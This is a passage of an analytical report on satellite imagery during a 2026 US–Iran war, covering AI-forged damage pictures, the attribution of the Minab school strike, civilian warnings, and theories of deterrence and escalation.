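The Tehran Times, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted the radar picture on X, where it had more than 950,000 views. DW matched the "before" half to a Google Earth image from 10 February 2025. Iran had attacked the Bahrain base, and genuine images of the damage existed, so readers who had heard about the attack had some reason to believe the forgery.

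The Ras Laffan picture came from an account impersonating MizarVision, the Chinese company that labels military aircraft in satellite images. The real company publishes only on Chinese platforms. Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst, told AFP that disinformation agents were exploiting open-source intelligence, which people had turned to as a way around censorship.

Professional newsrooms also made mistakes. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Der Spiegel, Die Zeit and other German outlets were affected by a case involving AI-made pictures from Iran. An Iranian photographer admitted supplying images from a Revolutionary Guards platform without labelling their source.

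### How reliable the detectors are

Some detectors look for a watermark. Google's AI tools add a hidden pattern called SynthID to the images they create, and Google's software can read it. A match is strong evidence that AI produced at least part of the picture, but someone could have used the tool to retouch a genuine photograph. The lack of a match is little evidence that a picture is genuine, because a forger can use another company's generator.

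Other programs estimate from the picture itself whether AI made it. One, ImageWhisperer, gave the picture of burning Qatari oil fields a 73% score for being AI-generated, although the Gemini watermark was visible in the corner. DW warns that such tools are known to flag genuine pictures as AI-generated, but gives no error rate.

Rare forgeries cause the same problem for these tools as rare damage does for radar maps: false alarms can outnumber correct detections. If one picture in 100 were forged, and a detector caught 90% of forgeries but wrongly flagged 5% of genuine pictures, about 85% of the pictures it flagged would be genuine. These errors matter because people already dismiss real images. EDMO describes a genuine photograph of a corpse in the rubble of Tehran in June 2025, which some people claimed came from Syria.

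Fact-checkers therefore relied heavily on comparing suspicious pictures with genuine ones. They needed only an archive image to expose the copied cars in Bahrain. Days after Planet extended its hold on new images indefinitely, Full Fact was able to show that the base in the Kuwait forgery did not exist.

Old pictures would be less useful for exposing a careful forgery. If someone takes a recent image of a real base and adds one burned hangar, the rest of the picture will match the archive. Refuting the fake takes a picture of the hangar from after the supposed strike. When a fake showed the airport terminal in Niamey, Niger, on fire, Vantor had such pictures, and they helped prove that the terminal was not burning. Withholding images of the Gulf removed this check. Sentinel-2 could still show that a whole base was intact, but not always that a single radar was. Jeffrey Lewis, who had counted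 the impacts at Nevatim in 2024, said that separating fact from fiction was "a lot harder" without recent satellite images.

### Missing pictures and doubtful ones

Censors probably gain more from keeping genuine pictures out of sight than from doubt about the pictures that do appear. Two events at Prince Sultan Air Base support this. In mid-March The Wall Street Journal reported that an Iranian strike had damaged five tankers there. President Trump replied that four had "virtually no damage", and free satellite images were too coarse to show who was right. When the photographs of the burned-out E-3 appeared two weeks later, forgeries were already widespread online. Journalists still verified the photographs within about a day, and no American official publicly called them fake.

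Doubt about whether a picture is real mainly causes delay. Specialists needed hours to assess the F-15E debris, and the false damage in the radar picture reached a large audience before the corrections did. A correction the next morning may be too late for someone deciding that day whether to leave a city. Brookings, an American research institute, notes that X pays users according to how many people see their posts, which rewards speed and drama. But once investigators have verified a picture, anyone can repeat their comparison, while a picture that a frightened witness has deleted may be gone for good. Some well-known Germans in the Emirates said they had removed posts because they were unsure what the rules allowed, according to EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*.

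Forgery also does little to help a government that wants to look safe. Most of the fakes in the table exaggerated the damage to American forces or Gulf oil sites. An invented fire at Ras Laffan can frighten investors as much as a real one, and Qatar's arrests of people who film left fewer genuine pictures that could disprove it. Iran could benefit more, since its media could spread forged successes while the shutdown hid losses at home. Even so, the Tehran Times forgery gave journalists a reason to distrust Iran's genuine satellite images, which The Washington Post then had to check one by one.

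## The Minab school strike and the safety of civilians

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. The attack killed about 120 children and remained the deadliest reported strike of the war. President Trump blamed Iran. Journalists and human rights groups used satellite images and videos to show that the attack was probably American, and US military investigators reached the same preliminary conclusion.

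### The school and the base next door

The school stands beside a compound of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. A 2013 satellite image in Amnesty International's *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) shows the building inside the military perimeter, with guard posts along the walls. The school and the compound became separate in 2016. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), a new inner wall and a street entrance with no security post appeared between February and September of that year. Two watchtowers less than 50 metres from the school also disappeared.

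By August 2017 the courtyard had football pitch markings. Anyone could have seen the play area on Google Earth, according to a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In an image from December 2025, people are standing in front of the school.

A satellite image taken at 10:23 a.m. on the day of the attack shows the school in Minab still intact. The first video of the damage was online by 11:47, so the missiles must have landed within those 84 minutes. The provincial governor gave the time as 10:45. Sky News and Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths in London, later put the first strikes at about 11:22.

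Four days after the attack, NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) showed damage to a clinic and other nearby buildings in satellite images from Planet. Scher and Van Den Hoek, who make radar damage maps, confirmed the strike points from the images. Human Rights Watch later found that weapons had directly struck at least eight structures and probably ten, leaving small round entry holes in some of the roofs. Amnesty International measured about 74 metres between the school and the nearest building that the attackers hit.

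This pattern is strong evidence against a volley of stray missiles. If buildings cover a fifth of a compound and ten stray weapons fall on it at random, the chance that all ten hit buildings is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The pattern alone does not rule out one stray missile among nine accurate ones. But Forensic Architecture and Sky News found that the school was the fourth of nine buildings hit within about 90 seconds, so a stray missile would have had to land during another party's attack.

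Jeffrey Lewis told NPR that American planners might not have updated their information about the site since the school became separate. He thought an American strike was more likely than an Israeli one because of Minab's location. Israel said it knew of no operation in the area.

### The missile in the video

On 8 March Iran's Mehr news agency released a seven-second video of a missile hitting a building in the compound, probably the clinic. Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero (2026), in *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school*, describe how Bellingcat checked it. Researchers compared the trees, walls, buildings and power poles with satellite images by hand. They used shadows to check the time of day, then found no signs that the video had been altered or made with AI. Associated Press' *New footage raises likelihood the US struck an Iranian school* reports that AP also did its own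 check of where the video was filmed.

Trevor Ball of Bellingcat identified the missile as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. Amnesty International reached the same conclusion from the missile's wings and large squared fins. The picture was poor, and in OPB's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) Lewis said only that the missile was consistent with a Tomahawk. A few other countries own Tomahawks, including Britain and Japan, but the United States was the only one of them fighting in this war.

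The Tomahawk missile in the video did not hit the school, though at first it seemed to have landed shortly after the strike that did. On 27 March, Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* used the angle of the sun in new videos to show that there had been two attacks, with the school apparently hit in the first. Samaneh Moafi of Forensic Architecture told Democracy Now! that the Tomahawk appears in footage of the second. Later reconstructions put that attack at about 2:30 p.m., some three hours after the first.

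The video therefore proves that the United States attacked the compound that day, but it is only indirect evidence about the missile that hit the school. Other evidence strengthens the case that the missile was American. On 4 March General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, had shown reporters a map of American and Israeli strikes that included Minab. Iranian state television published pictures of missile fragments on 9 March, and The New York Times found a US Defense Department code on the fragments. But Amnesty International could not confirm that a Tomahawk had hit the school itself, and Iranian officials could have collected the fragments elsewhere in the compound.

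### Denials and the American finding

On 7 March Trump said of the Minab school strike, "That was done by Iran," adding that Iranian weapons "have no accuracy whatsoever". After the video appeared, he suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks too, but the White House offered no evidence. He also said he would accept the findings of the military investigation. On 10 March Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that open source was "not the place to determine what did or did not happen".

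The next day The New York Times (2026) reported that military investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible. The attackers had used outdated information about the building. People briefed on the inquiry said investigators had not yet established why, or who had failed to check the information.

In July Egypt Independent carried a CNN report that the investigators had submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official said the delay since then was due to a further review, undertaken because the failures went back years. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* also cites CNN's finding that intelligence systems had warned that the target information was out of date, but the warnings were ignored. In September officials told Bloomberg that cuts to civilian-protection staff and overreliance on AI had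 also contributed.

The government has still not published the report. Frankel (2026) noted on 1 July, in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, that the government had not directly accepted blame either. Michigan Public reported in April that the United States had taken responsibility, but only anonymous officials had done so.

On 13 July, lawmakers demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation into the school strike (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams (*Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). Crust News, citing Bloomberg, added that the report had been nearly finished for months (*Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*,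 2026). On 9 November, six days after the vote, the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing.

### How many people died

Nearly all the death tolls come from Iranian officials or state media, and they differ:

| Source | Date in 2026 | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Mizan, the Iranian judiciary's news agency | 3 March | 66 boys, 54 girls, 26 teachers and four parents (150) |
| Iranian state media | 4 March | 168 |
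| Iranian media, as Bellingcat reported | 27 March | At least 175 |
| Minab's prosecutor | 9 April | 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported | July | 168 children and 14 adults (182) |
| Forensic Architecture and Sky News | July | At least 121 children and 26 teachers |

The prosecutor's figure is probably the most reliable. It came after officials spent weeks identifying remains, and it lowered a toll that Iran had already publicised, which a government exaggerating for propaganda would have little reason to do. The figure of 168 children probably arose when someone mistook the earlier total for the number of children.

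Because of Iran's internet shutdown, Human Rights Watch could not safely speak to witnesses of the Minab school strike or victims' relatives. Its researchers found 82 names in official lists and on coffins and body bags, and at least 63 of those people appeared to be children. Satellite images showed ground preparation at a cemetery on 1 March and rows of new graves by 4 March. An aerial picture showed at least 100 graves, but the group could not confirm that all of them were for people who died at the school.

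### What the early images added

Planet's restrictions did not cover the whole of Iran until the second week of March. By then journalists had already published the most important pictures of Minab. Much of the case could have been made without them:

| Conclusion | With recent sharp images | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had bombed a school | 28 February | 28 February, from videos and old satellite images |
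| The school was separate from the base | As soon as anyone checked | The same, from old images |
| The attack also hit the base | 28 February | 28 February, from smoke plumes in the videos |
| Accurate weapons had struck many separate buildings | 4 March | Uncertain |
| The United States was probably responsible | 4–6 March | 8 March, from the Tomahawk video |

An investigator at New Lines Magazine learned of the strike from Telegram within an hour of starting to look. Human Rights Watch could see at least seven other impact sites in a low-resolution image from 2 March. The school is about seven Sentinel-2 pixels from the nearest target, so even free images might have shown the two as separate sites, though they would not have shown the entry holes.

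The sharp images therefore brought the public case against the United States forward by up to four days. That mattered because, from Trump's statement on 7 March until the video appeared the next day, the pattern of precise hits was the main public evidence that he was wrong. If Planet had delayed all images of Iran by 14 days from the start, a picture taken on 4 March would have come out on 18 March, a week after the military's finding leaked.

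Without the pictures, investigators would also have had to rely on the video for more than it could easily support. It came from a news agency close to one of the warring governments and did not show the school being hit. Carlos Gonzales, Bellingcat's head of research, made a similar point in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). He said a delay mainly affected how sure investigators could be early on, and that older images would still help them locate videos.

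Automated analysis played no visible part in this. Videos had told everyone where to look, and people compared the images by eye.

### The duty to check a target

Under the laws of war, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must choose their weapons and timing to limit harm to civilians, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances prevent it. Even an attack on a military target is illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

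Saturday is a school day in Iran, and Human Rights Watch knew of no warning before the strike. In *Iran* (2026), it argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The old satellite images support this because they show that a check would have taken little effort. The wall had been visible for more than nine years, and the United States had far better sources than Google Earth.

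The defending side has duties too. Amnesty International says Iran should not have put a school next to a military compound. Iran's failure does not release an attacker from its own obligations.

An unlawful attack is a war crime only if someone acted deliberately or recklessly. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a serious risk. Satellite images can show what the planners could have known, but not what they knew. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had acted recklessly and committed a war crime. The unpublished report may contain the best evidence on this point, particularly about who saw the warnings and what they did.

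### Attribution and accountability

The Minab case is good evidence that open damage data can help establish who attacked civilians, but weaker evidence that this leads to accountability. The military had begun investigating by 4 March, and officials later told Bloomberg that the Pentagon knew within hours that the strike was American. Investigators probably learned little from open sources, but those sources made the denial much harder to sustain and may have encouraged officials to talk to reporters.

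Public evidence came later for another strike on the same day, a missile attack that killed at least 21 people at a sports hall in Lamerd, also in southern Iran. Central Command denied responsibility and blamed Iran. The New York Times concluded on 30 March that the weapon was an American Precision Strike Missile, and BBC Verify agreed four days later. The delay may have had more to do with the little attention Lamerd received than with a shortage of images.

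Investigators continued to find possible violations after the American companies cut off their images. Koettl reports that The New York Times showed how the United States had bombed what appeared to be a drinking-water facility. He says the strike could be a war crime if it was deliberate. An image can show tanks and pipes, but not whether the planners knew what they were for. The limits on images did not stop this kind of work altogether, but journalists may have missed other cases.

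### Warning people before an attack

News of attacks elsewhere prompted the school in Minab to close. A resident told Amnesty International that staff began calling parents at about 10 a.m., roughly 15 minutes before a nationwide order to close schools. Later accounts put the school's decision closer to 11. Many children came from outlying villages, and their families could not arrive in time. The internet shutdown must have made such warnings harder to spread, since traffic in Iran fell by 98% that day.

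The best-known attempt to automate warnings is Sentry, which the technology company Hala Systems launched in Syria in 2016. Volunteers near air bases watched for aircraft taking off and entered each one's type, position and heading in a phone app. Software compared each sighting with earlier flights and the attacks that had followed them, then estimated which towns were at risk and when the aircraft might arrive. People received the warnings through messaging apps and sirens, usually several minutes before an attack. A jet flying at 800 kilometres an hour takes seven and a half minutes to cover 100 kilometres, which gives people time to reach a basement but not to leave a city.

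Hala has estimated that the warnings reduced casualties by 20–30% in heavily bombed areas. The company's estimate does not come from a randomised trial, so it depends on an assumption about how many people would have been killed or injured without the warnings. Suppose 100 air strikes caused 200 casualties before a town had sirens, and another 100 caused 150 afterwards. Casualties per strike would have fallen by 25%, but the same fall could have occurred even if nobody heeded the sirens, provided a quarter of the residents had left in the meantime. If the later strikes used heavier bombs, the extra casualties could hide a real benefit from the sirens.

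Sentry may still have saved many lives, because people in a basement are safer from most bombs than people in the street. A stronger test would compare strikes that had a warning with similar strikes in the same town and month where the system failed, and would account for how many people were present.

Sentry mainly used information about aircraft, not damage. But it also needed to know where earlier flights had dropped their bombs, so censorship of impact sites could make such a system less accurate. Sentry would have been little help in Minab, because people watching air bases, as they did in Syria, could not have seen a Tomahawk leave an American ship. Airlines can sometimes use public flight data to recognize danger, but the data give people on the ground no comparable warning of a missile.

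Damage maps are more useful for deciding where it is safe to go or return to. A road bombed yesterday may be impassable, and a district hit repeatedly may be worth avoiding. But maps that appear every week or two are too slow for someone fleeing tonight. The method may also have missed damage in areas without flags, so a family that treats a blank map as proof of safety could be worse off than one with no map.

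### Aid, repair and air defences

Aid agencies and lenders use remote damage assessments. In 2024 the World Bank and the United Nations used remotely collected data to estimate that the war had done $18.5 billion of damage to Gaza's infrastructure by the end of January. Such an estimate can help donors decide how much money to set aside and which sectors need it most, but it does not measure how many more people received water or shelter because the data were public.

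The benefit depends on who lacks the information. Engineers at a bombed waterworks already know that it has stopped, but an aid agency abroad may not. An image could help the agency find the plant and estimate how much pipe to send. Someone on site would still have to report whether the pumps work and how many homes have lost water. Agencies could often get such images privately, so helping civilians does not always require publishing them.

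Public knowledge of how well air defences work could also affect safety. The Telegraph estimated that the share of Iranian missiles getting through Israel's defences rose from about 2% to 16% in the first week of the June 2025 war. If Iran fired 50 missiles, one would get through at the lower rate and eight at the higher. Someone who believed the lower figure might stay in bed during an alert, or put off repairing a shelter. But the estimate appeared after the war, so Israelis could not have acted on it at the time, and it does not show that anyone would have done so.

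Governments have overstated the performance of their defences before. In February 1991 President George H. W. Bush said that Patriot missiles had intercepted 41 of the 42 Iraqi Scuds they engaged. After the war, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined news videos of the engagements and found no clear evidence that any Patriot had destroyed a warhead. Their work shows that public video can be used to correct an official claim, but not that the correction made civilians safer.

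A government can avoid much of this problem without publishing impact sites. It can tell people plainly that the defences are letting more missiles through and that they should go to shelters, while withholding the exact rate and the names of the bases. This only works if people trust the warnings, and they may not if the government has already exaggerated its success.

### The risk of helping a second strike

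Open images could also harm civilians by showing an attacker what is still standing. The strongest evidence that information has guided weapons comes from court cases in Ukraine, but it concerns informers who reported targets privately, not damage maps that were made public. The public video blamed for the strike on the Retroville shopping centre in Kyiv showed troops rather than damage. CJR noted a lack of evidence that Iran used American companies' images. That does not rule it out, because an army that bought the images through a third party would probably keep quiet about it.

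The danger is greatest soon after a strike, when rescuers gather. According to Forensic Architecture and Sky News, families and rescuers were still on the ground in Minab when the second wave arrived. Satellite images from 2 March could not have contributed to an attack on 28 February. A live video of a crowd could help an attacker who wanted to kill rescuers. That is a good reason to delay such videos for a few hours, but not to withhold satellite images for months.

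Public information might have prevented some of the harm in Minab. The first video was online by 11:47 a.m., and Iranian news outlets were calling the building a girls' school from 1:47 p.m., about 43 minutes before the second wave. Forensic Architecture argues that American forces had a chance to reconsider after these reports. Forty-three minutes may have been too short for an unverified report to reach the right officer and stop a planned strike. But the video had been public for more than two and a half hours by the second wave, and a military that monitors open sources to find targets could also monitor them for signs that it has hit the wrong one.

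### Who is believed

Emily Tripp, the director of Airwars, told CJR that the blackout had exposed a larger problem than the loss of images, because investigators increasingly need expensive satellite pictures before people with the power to act will believe an account of civilian harm. If she is right, each investigation that relies on images may make it a little harder for witnesses without them to be believed.

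Minab offers some support for this. In Middle East Eye's *Iranian girls killed by ‘double-tap’ strikes on Minab school*, two medics and the parent of a dead child said that a second missile had hit the school and killed pupils sheltering in a prayer hall. Satellite images showed a half-collapsed building, which could look much the same after one missile or two. Later investigations concluded that two missiles had hit the school. An editor who had waited for an image to confirm the second missile might never have published the witnesses' account.

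Witnesses in Iran were not free to speak. Amnesty International found that the authorities had forced some bereaved families to take part in a state funeral and had filmed injured children in the ruins for propaganda. Outsiders therefore had reason to distrust statements that came through official channels, even when they were true. Images gave them a check that neither the Iranian nor the US government controlled, at least until the US government asked the satellite companies to stop providing them.

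Tripp's objection therefore applies more strongly to requiring images than to using them. A missing picture should count against a witness only if a picture would probably have shown what the witness described. A clear image of an intact roof is good evidence against a claim that the building collapsed, but almost no evidence against a claim that shrapnel came through a window and killed someone inside.

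## Deterrence and escalation when damage becomes public

A government may play down an attack to avoid having to respond. Twice before the 2026 war, Iran fired missiles at an American base in limited retaliation, and American officials minimised the harm. Satellite images, and in one case medical reports, later showed that the officials had understated it. Neither disclosure led to another round of strikes.

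### Al Asad, January 2020

On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, a powerful Iranian general. Five days later Iran fired 16 ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, and 11 of them landed at Al Asad air base, according to CBS News' *Who would live and who would die*. About half of the 2,000 troops there had left beforehand.

President Trump wrote "All is well!" shortly after the Iranian attack. Later that day he said that no Americans had been harmed and that the bases had suffered "only minimal damage", according to RFE/RL (2020). Planet photographed Al Asad the same day. NPR's *Satellite Photos Reveal Extent Of Damage From Iranian Strike On Air Base* reports that analysts at the Middlebury Institute found at least five damaged structures. Reuters counted seven damaged or destroyed buildings in the American part of the base, according to Deccan Herald's *Satellite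 photos show damage to US base in Iraq*.

The injuries took longer to emerge. On 16 January Central Command confirmed that it had flown 11 people out of Iraq for further screening, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon dismisses idea that injuries from Iranian base attack were downplayed*. The Pentagon's count of brain injuries reached 34 on 24 January, WHYY (2020) reported. It had passed 100 by 12 February, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, posted *The Iranian Missile Strike Did Far More Damage Than Trump Admits* (2020).

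Symptoms of a brain injury can take days to appear, which explains part of the delay. But Trump was still calling the injuries "headaches" on 22 January. Defense One's *As Toll Mounts, Trump Downplays Injuries Suffered in Iranian Attack* (2020) suggests that the government may have minimised them to calm the crisis. The Pentagon denied any political motive, and a senior commander said the White House had not influenced what the military disclosed.

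According to a history that Defense One cites, the Pentagon obscured an Iranian missile attack in an earlier case, in 1988, to avoid having to respond. Iran had fired Chinese-made Silkworm missiles at American ships during a one-day naval battle, and the United States had already declared the use of Silkworms a "red line". Because the Pentagon obscured the attack, the sailors who had come under fire did not receive the usual combat ribbon.

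In 2020 the United States' threshold for retaliating against Iran was the death of an American. General Frank McKenzie, who led Central Command, later said "we had a plan to retaliate if Americans died", according to Stars and Stripes' *New footage shows Iran's missile strike on US compound in Iraq*. The United States could therefore hold back despite pictures of wrecked hangars, however much they embarrassed the president.

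### Al Udeid, June 2025

On 23 June 2025 Iran attacked Al Udeid in Qatar in response to the American bombing of three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran gave advance notice, and the United States had already moved its aircraft away. Trump called the attack a "very weak response". He said that defenders had intercepted 13 of 14 missiles and let the other one go because it was heading in a "nonthreatening" direction. A ceasefire between Israel and Iran quickly followed.

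One missile in Iran's attack on the Qatar air base on 23 June 2025 hit a dome containing a $15 million satellite terminal for secure communications. Satellite images from Planet show the dome in place on the morning of the attack and gone by 25 June. The broadcaster Iran International reported the damage first, and Gambrell (2025) published an analysis of the images on 11 July in *Pentagon acknowledges Iran's attack on Qatar air base hit dome*. The Pentagon confirmed the hit within hours, 18 days after the attack, but said that the damage was minimal and the base fully operational.

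The images also contradicted Iranian claims. Iran's Supreme National Security Council had said the attack "smashed" the base, and a hard-line cleric who advised the supreme leader said it had destroyed all the equipment there. The base looked largely untouched apart from the dome and some damage to a nearby building.

Both governments had described the attack in ways that made it easier to stop fighting. Iran could tell its people that it had struck a heavy blow, and Trump could tell Americans that there was nothing to avenge. An accurate picture of the damage weakened both accounts, but by the time AP published its analysis, the ceasefire had held for more than two weeks.

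### What two quiet endings can show

These cases show that a leader can survive the exposure of hidden damage without ordering a new attack, but they are poor evidence that exposure is generally safe. No American died in either attack, both governments wanted to stop, and much of the information came out after the immediate danger had passed.

Two cases would also be too few to draw a conclusion from, even under harsher conditions. If each disclosure had a 30% chance of provoking another strike, there would still be a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) that neither did.

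Townsend (2021), in *The Remote Sensing Revolution Threat*, describes two opposing readings of the Al Asad pictures that Planet released. In one, they gave Iran a damage assessment it probably could not have made itself, since it could not fly aircraft over the base unopposed. In the other, they showed the public that the damage was limited, which calmed speculation and supported the view that Iran was only saving face. Townsend, an American army officer, concludes that in hindsight the release did no harm to national security, because Iran did not strike again. But releasing the pictures was still a risk, because they could have helped Iran carry out a second attack.

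### Shared knowledge and bargaining

One argument for openness comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). War is costly, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon asks what stops rational leaders from finding it.

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each of them, and a war would cost each 10. If both think the attacker has a 50% chance of winning, each expects to gain 50 − 10 = 40 by fighting. Any division that gives the attacker between 40 and 60 is then better than war for both. But if the attacker believes its chance is 80%, it expects 70 from a war and will refuse anything less. The defender, which still thinks the chance is 50%, will give up no more than 60, so they cannot agree.

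Now suppose satellite pictures show that most of the attacker's missiles missed their targets, and the attacker lowers its estimate to 60%. It would then accept 50, so a deal becomes possible again. The same reasoning applies during a war, when each side is deciding whether to go on.

An attacker has little reason to believe a defender who says the missiles missed. Fearon points out that states gain by exaggerating their strength and their willingness to fight. If a rival demanded less whenever it heard a threat, every state would make the threat, and the rival would learn nothing from it. Unlike Iran's own pictures of American bases, an image from an independent company avoids this problem because neither government chose what it shows.

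States also conceal strengths that an enemy could counter if it knew about them. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance if it struck at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to far more than 100%. Japan knew more about both armies, and Fearon argues that this private knowledge caused much of the disagreement.

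Damage images can shorten a war in this way only if uncertainty about damage is one of the things preventing a settlement, and often it is not. Fearon shows that states can agree completely on their relative strength and still fight because one misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer. They can also fight because neither trusts the other to keep a bargain later.

Pictures of damage also don't show all of a side's remaining strength. According to the Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, CSIS estimated that the United States used at least 190 THAAD interceptors between 28 February and 8 April 2026, or 53% of its pre-war stock. Nobody could have determined that figure from satellite images, but it probably matters more to the next round of fighting than the number of damaged warehouse roofs.

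### Secrecy and restraint

The main argument on the other side, made in *Secret Wars* (Carson, 2018), starts from a puzzle about the Korean War. By the early 1950s the CIA knew that Soviet pilots were fighting Americans over North Korea. It reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved in the war and that they flew more than 150 aircraft in daily combat. Yet according to *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019), Washington kept Moscow's secret for decades.

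Carson argues that both governments stayed quiet to keep the war limited. If the American public had known about the Soviet pilots, hawks could have demanded an attack on the Soviet Union. Each government's silence also showed the other that it did not want a wider war. Carson compares this to a theatre, where rivals fight "backstage" and present a smaller conflict to the audience.

Carson's cases are mostly about who took part in a war, not how much damage an attack did. Nobody doubted that Iran had fired at Al Asad or Al Udeid. Carson's argument can be extended to such attacks only if the leader of the side that was hit wants the fighting to stop and the enemy takes the leader's silence as restraint rather than fear. The public must also be likely to demand revenge if it learns how bad the damage was, and the leader must be able to keep it from finding out.

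Al Asad fits the first condition and perhaps the last. Whether it fits the second is doubtful, because Americans learned of more than 100 brain injuries and did not force Trump to retaliate. But they learned gradually, over five weeks, and a report of 100 wounded on the first morning might have had a very different effect.

Carson distinguishes knowledge from acknowledgement, and Winter-Levy stresses that a government that refuses to confirm what everyone suspects still has more freedom than one that has admitted it. This may be why officials so often decline to comment on images of damage. Winter-Levy also notes that Carson says little about commercial satellites, though he expects governments to rely more on such "open secrecy" as exposure becomes common.

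*Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program*, an article on the political science website Good Authority, argues that commercial satellites leave governments less room to act out of public view. Early in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, only the government had pictures of the Soviet missiles, so President Kennedy could decide what to do before the public knew about them. In 2021, private researchers used Planet's satellite images to find more than 100 suspected missile silos in China. US Strategic Command then all but confirmed the discovery. It had probably known about the silos already and may have kept quiet partly to avoid pressure for a tougher policy.

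The drawback of secrecy in a democracy is that voters cannot judge a war if their leaders hide the harm to the country's own forces. A leader who wants to avoid escalation would often also be embarrassed by the truth.

### Visible weakness and visible strength

A third argument concerns what an enemy learns from pictures of the damage. The enemy may attack again if they show that a base has no shelters or that its radar is gone, but it may decide that another heavy salvo would be a waste if they show that the last one did little harm. In either case, the enemy must learn something new from the pictures that is enough to change its decision.

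Images of damage can affect deterrence on both sides. At Al Asad, they seemed to show that some missiles had hit the centre of buildings. CSIS's *Uncomfortable Lessons* (2020), by the missile analyst Ian Williams, cited this as proof that Iranian missiles had become accurate enough to disrupt an air base. The images revealed an American weakness, since the base had no missile defences, but also an Iranian strength that might make Washington more careful about attacking Iran.

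Williams thought the attack showed that American deterrence had "eroded to a new low", because Iran had openly risked killing American soldiers. Iran's later attacks on American bases are consistent with this. But in both 2025 and 2026 the United States had bombed Iran first, so Iran would have had a reason to respond even if nobody had published a picture of Al Asad.

Governments also use satellites to display strength. Igor Morić, a researcher at Princeton, told Scientific American that Russia had left a new bomber outside long enough for American satellites to see it. He warned that too much visibility could be dangerous between nuclear powers. If the United States always knew where China's mobile launchers were, China might doubt that it could retaliate after a first strike, which could make nuclear war more likely.

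### Experiments on public opinion

The argument for secrecy depends on how the public reacts, which researchers can test more easily than the decisions of generals. In January 2020, the month of the Al Asad attack, Erik Lin-Greenberg and Theo Milonopoulos ran two experiments in a survey of 2,067 Americans (Lin-Greenberg, lecture slides, in *Information Disclosure*).

In one experiment, people read that, according to the president, a rival country was speeding up its nuclear weapons programme and preparing to test a missile that could reach the United States. They then read that either the CIA, Planet or the Brookings Institution had released images of the rival's sites, which either confirmed or contradicted the president. The researchers expected a contradiction to reduce belief in the president and support for the president's policies. The other experiment tested whether people would favour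 more assertive policies after a private company revealed something the government had not acknowledged.

Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021), in *Private Eyes in the Sky*, found that commercial images shifted public opinion. Depending on what they showed, the images strengthened or weakened the effect of similar information from the government. In the Good Authority article, the two researchers add that such images can create pressure for or against confrontation.

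People's ratings of the sources help explain why a private company can compete with the CIA. They rated American intelligence agencies at 3.77 for capability on a five-point scale, and commercial firms at 3.29. But they also thought the agencies were more politicised, rating them at 3.16 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.89 for the firms.

The experiments varied the source and the message, so they are good evidence that the images themselves changed people's answers, but they are weaker evidence of how people would react to a real attack. The scenario concerned a rival's weapons rather than burning American barracks, and respondents did not hear politicians from both parties argue over what the images meant. The sample also had too many veterans and too few Hispanic and better-off people. Most importantly, a change in public opinion leads to escalation only if a leader gives way to it.

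### Spy satellites and serious disputes

In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) examined pairs of countries from 1950 to 2010, recording which countries had reconnaissance satellites and which pairs had military disputes with many casualties. These disputes were significantly less likely if either the potential attacker or the target had satellites, and the effect was strongest when both did.

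Writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Early and Gartzke say the result holds after accounting for military power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. They think satellites work by removing surprise. A country that knows it is being watched cannot secretly assemble an invasion force, and its neighbour has less reason to strike first out of fear. Unlike a human spy, a satellite remains useful after its target learns about it.

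The finding does not settle the question of war damage. It is mostly about governments' own satellite images, which they often kept secret, and about preparations for war rather than destruction during it. Countries with spy satellites also tended to have nuclear weapons, which could deter major attacks on their own. Only about ten years of the data overlap with the period when sharp commercial images were widely available. In Good Authority, Early and Gartzke describe their test of those images as limited, though it too suggested a lower risk of attack.

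They published that article in early 2022, when commercial satellites were showing Russian troops gathering around Ukraine. They thought that Russia would need a large force to invade without surprise, and that its size "could give Putin pause". After Putin invaded weeks later, Gartzke and Early argued that satellites had still made aggression less useful, because Ukrainian soldiers knew where Russia was preparing to strike.

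The American build-up before February 2026 was also visible for weeks, and Iran had its own satellite by then. The war therefore broke out between two countries that could watch each other from space, the situation in which Early and Gartzke found the strongest restraint. Two wars cannot overturn a pattern drawn from six decades, because some wars will still occur when the risk is lower, but they show that a determined country can attack without strategic surprise.

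Middle East Forum's *The Glass Battlefield* makes the bolder claim that commercial images have irrevocably changed the information available in war. It uses a more recent case, the conflict between Iran and Israel, which can illustrate such a change but cannot isolate the effect of the images.

### The Gulf bases in 2026

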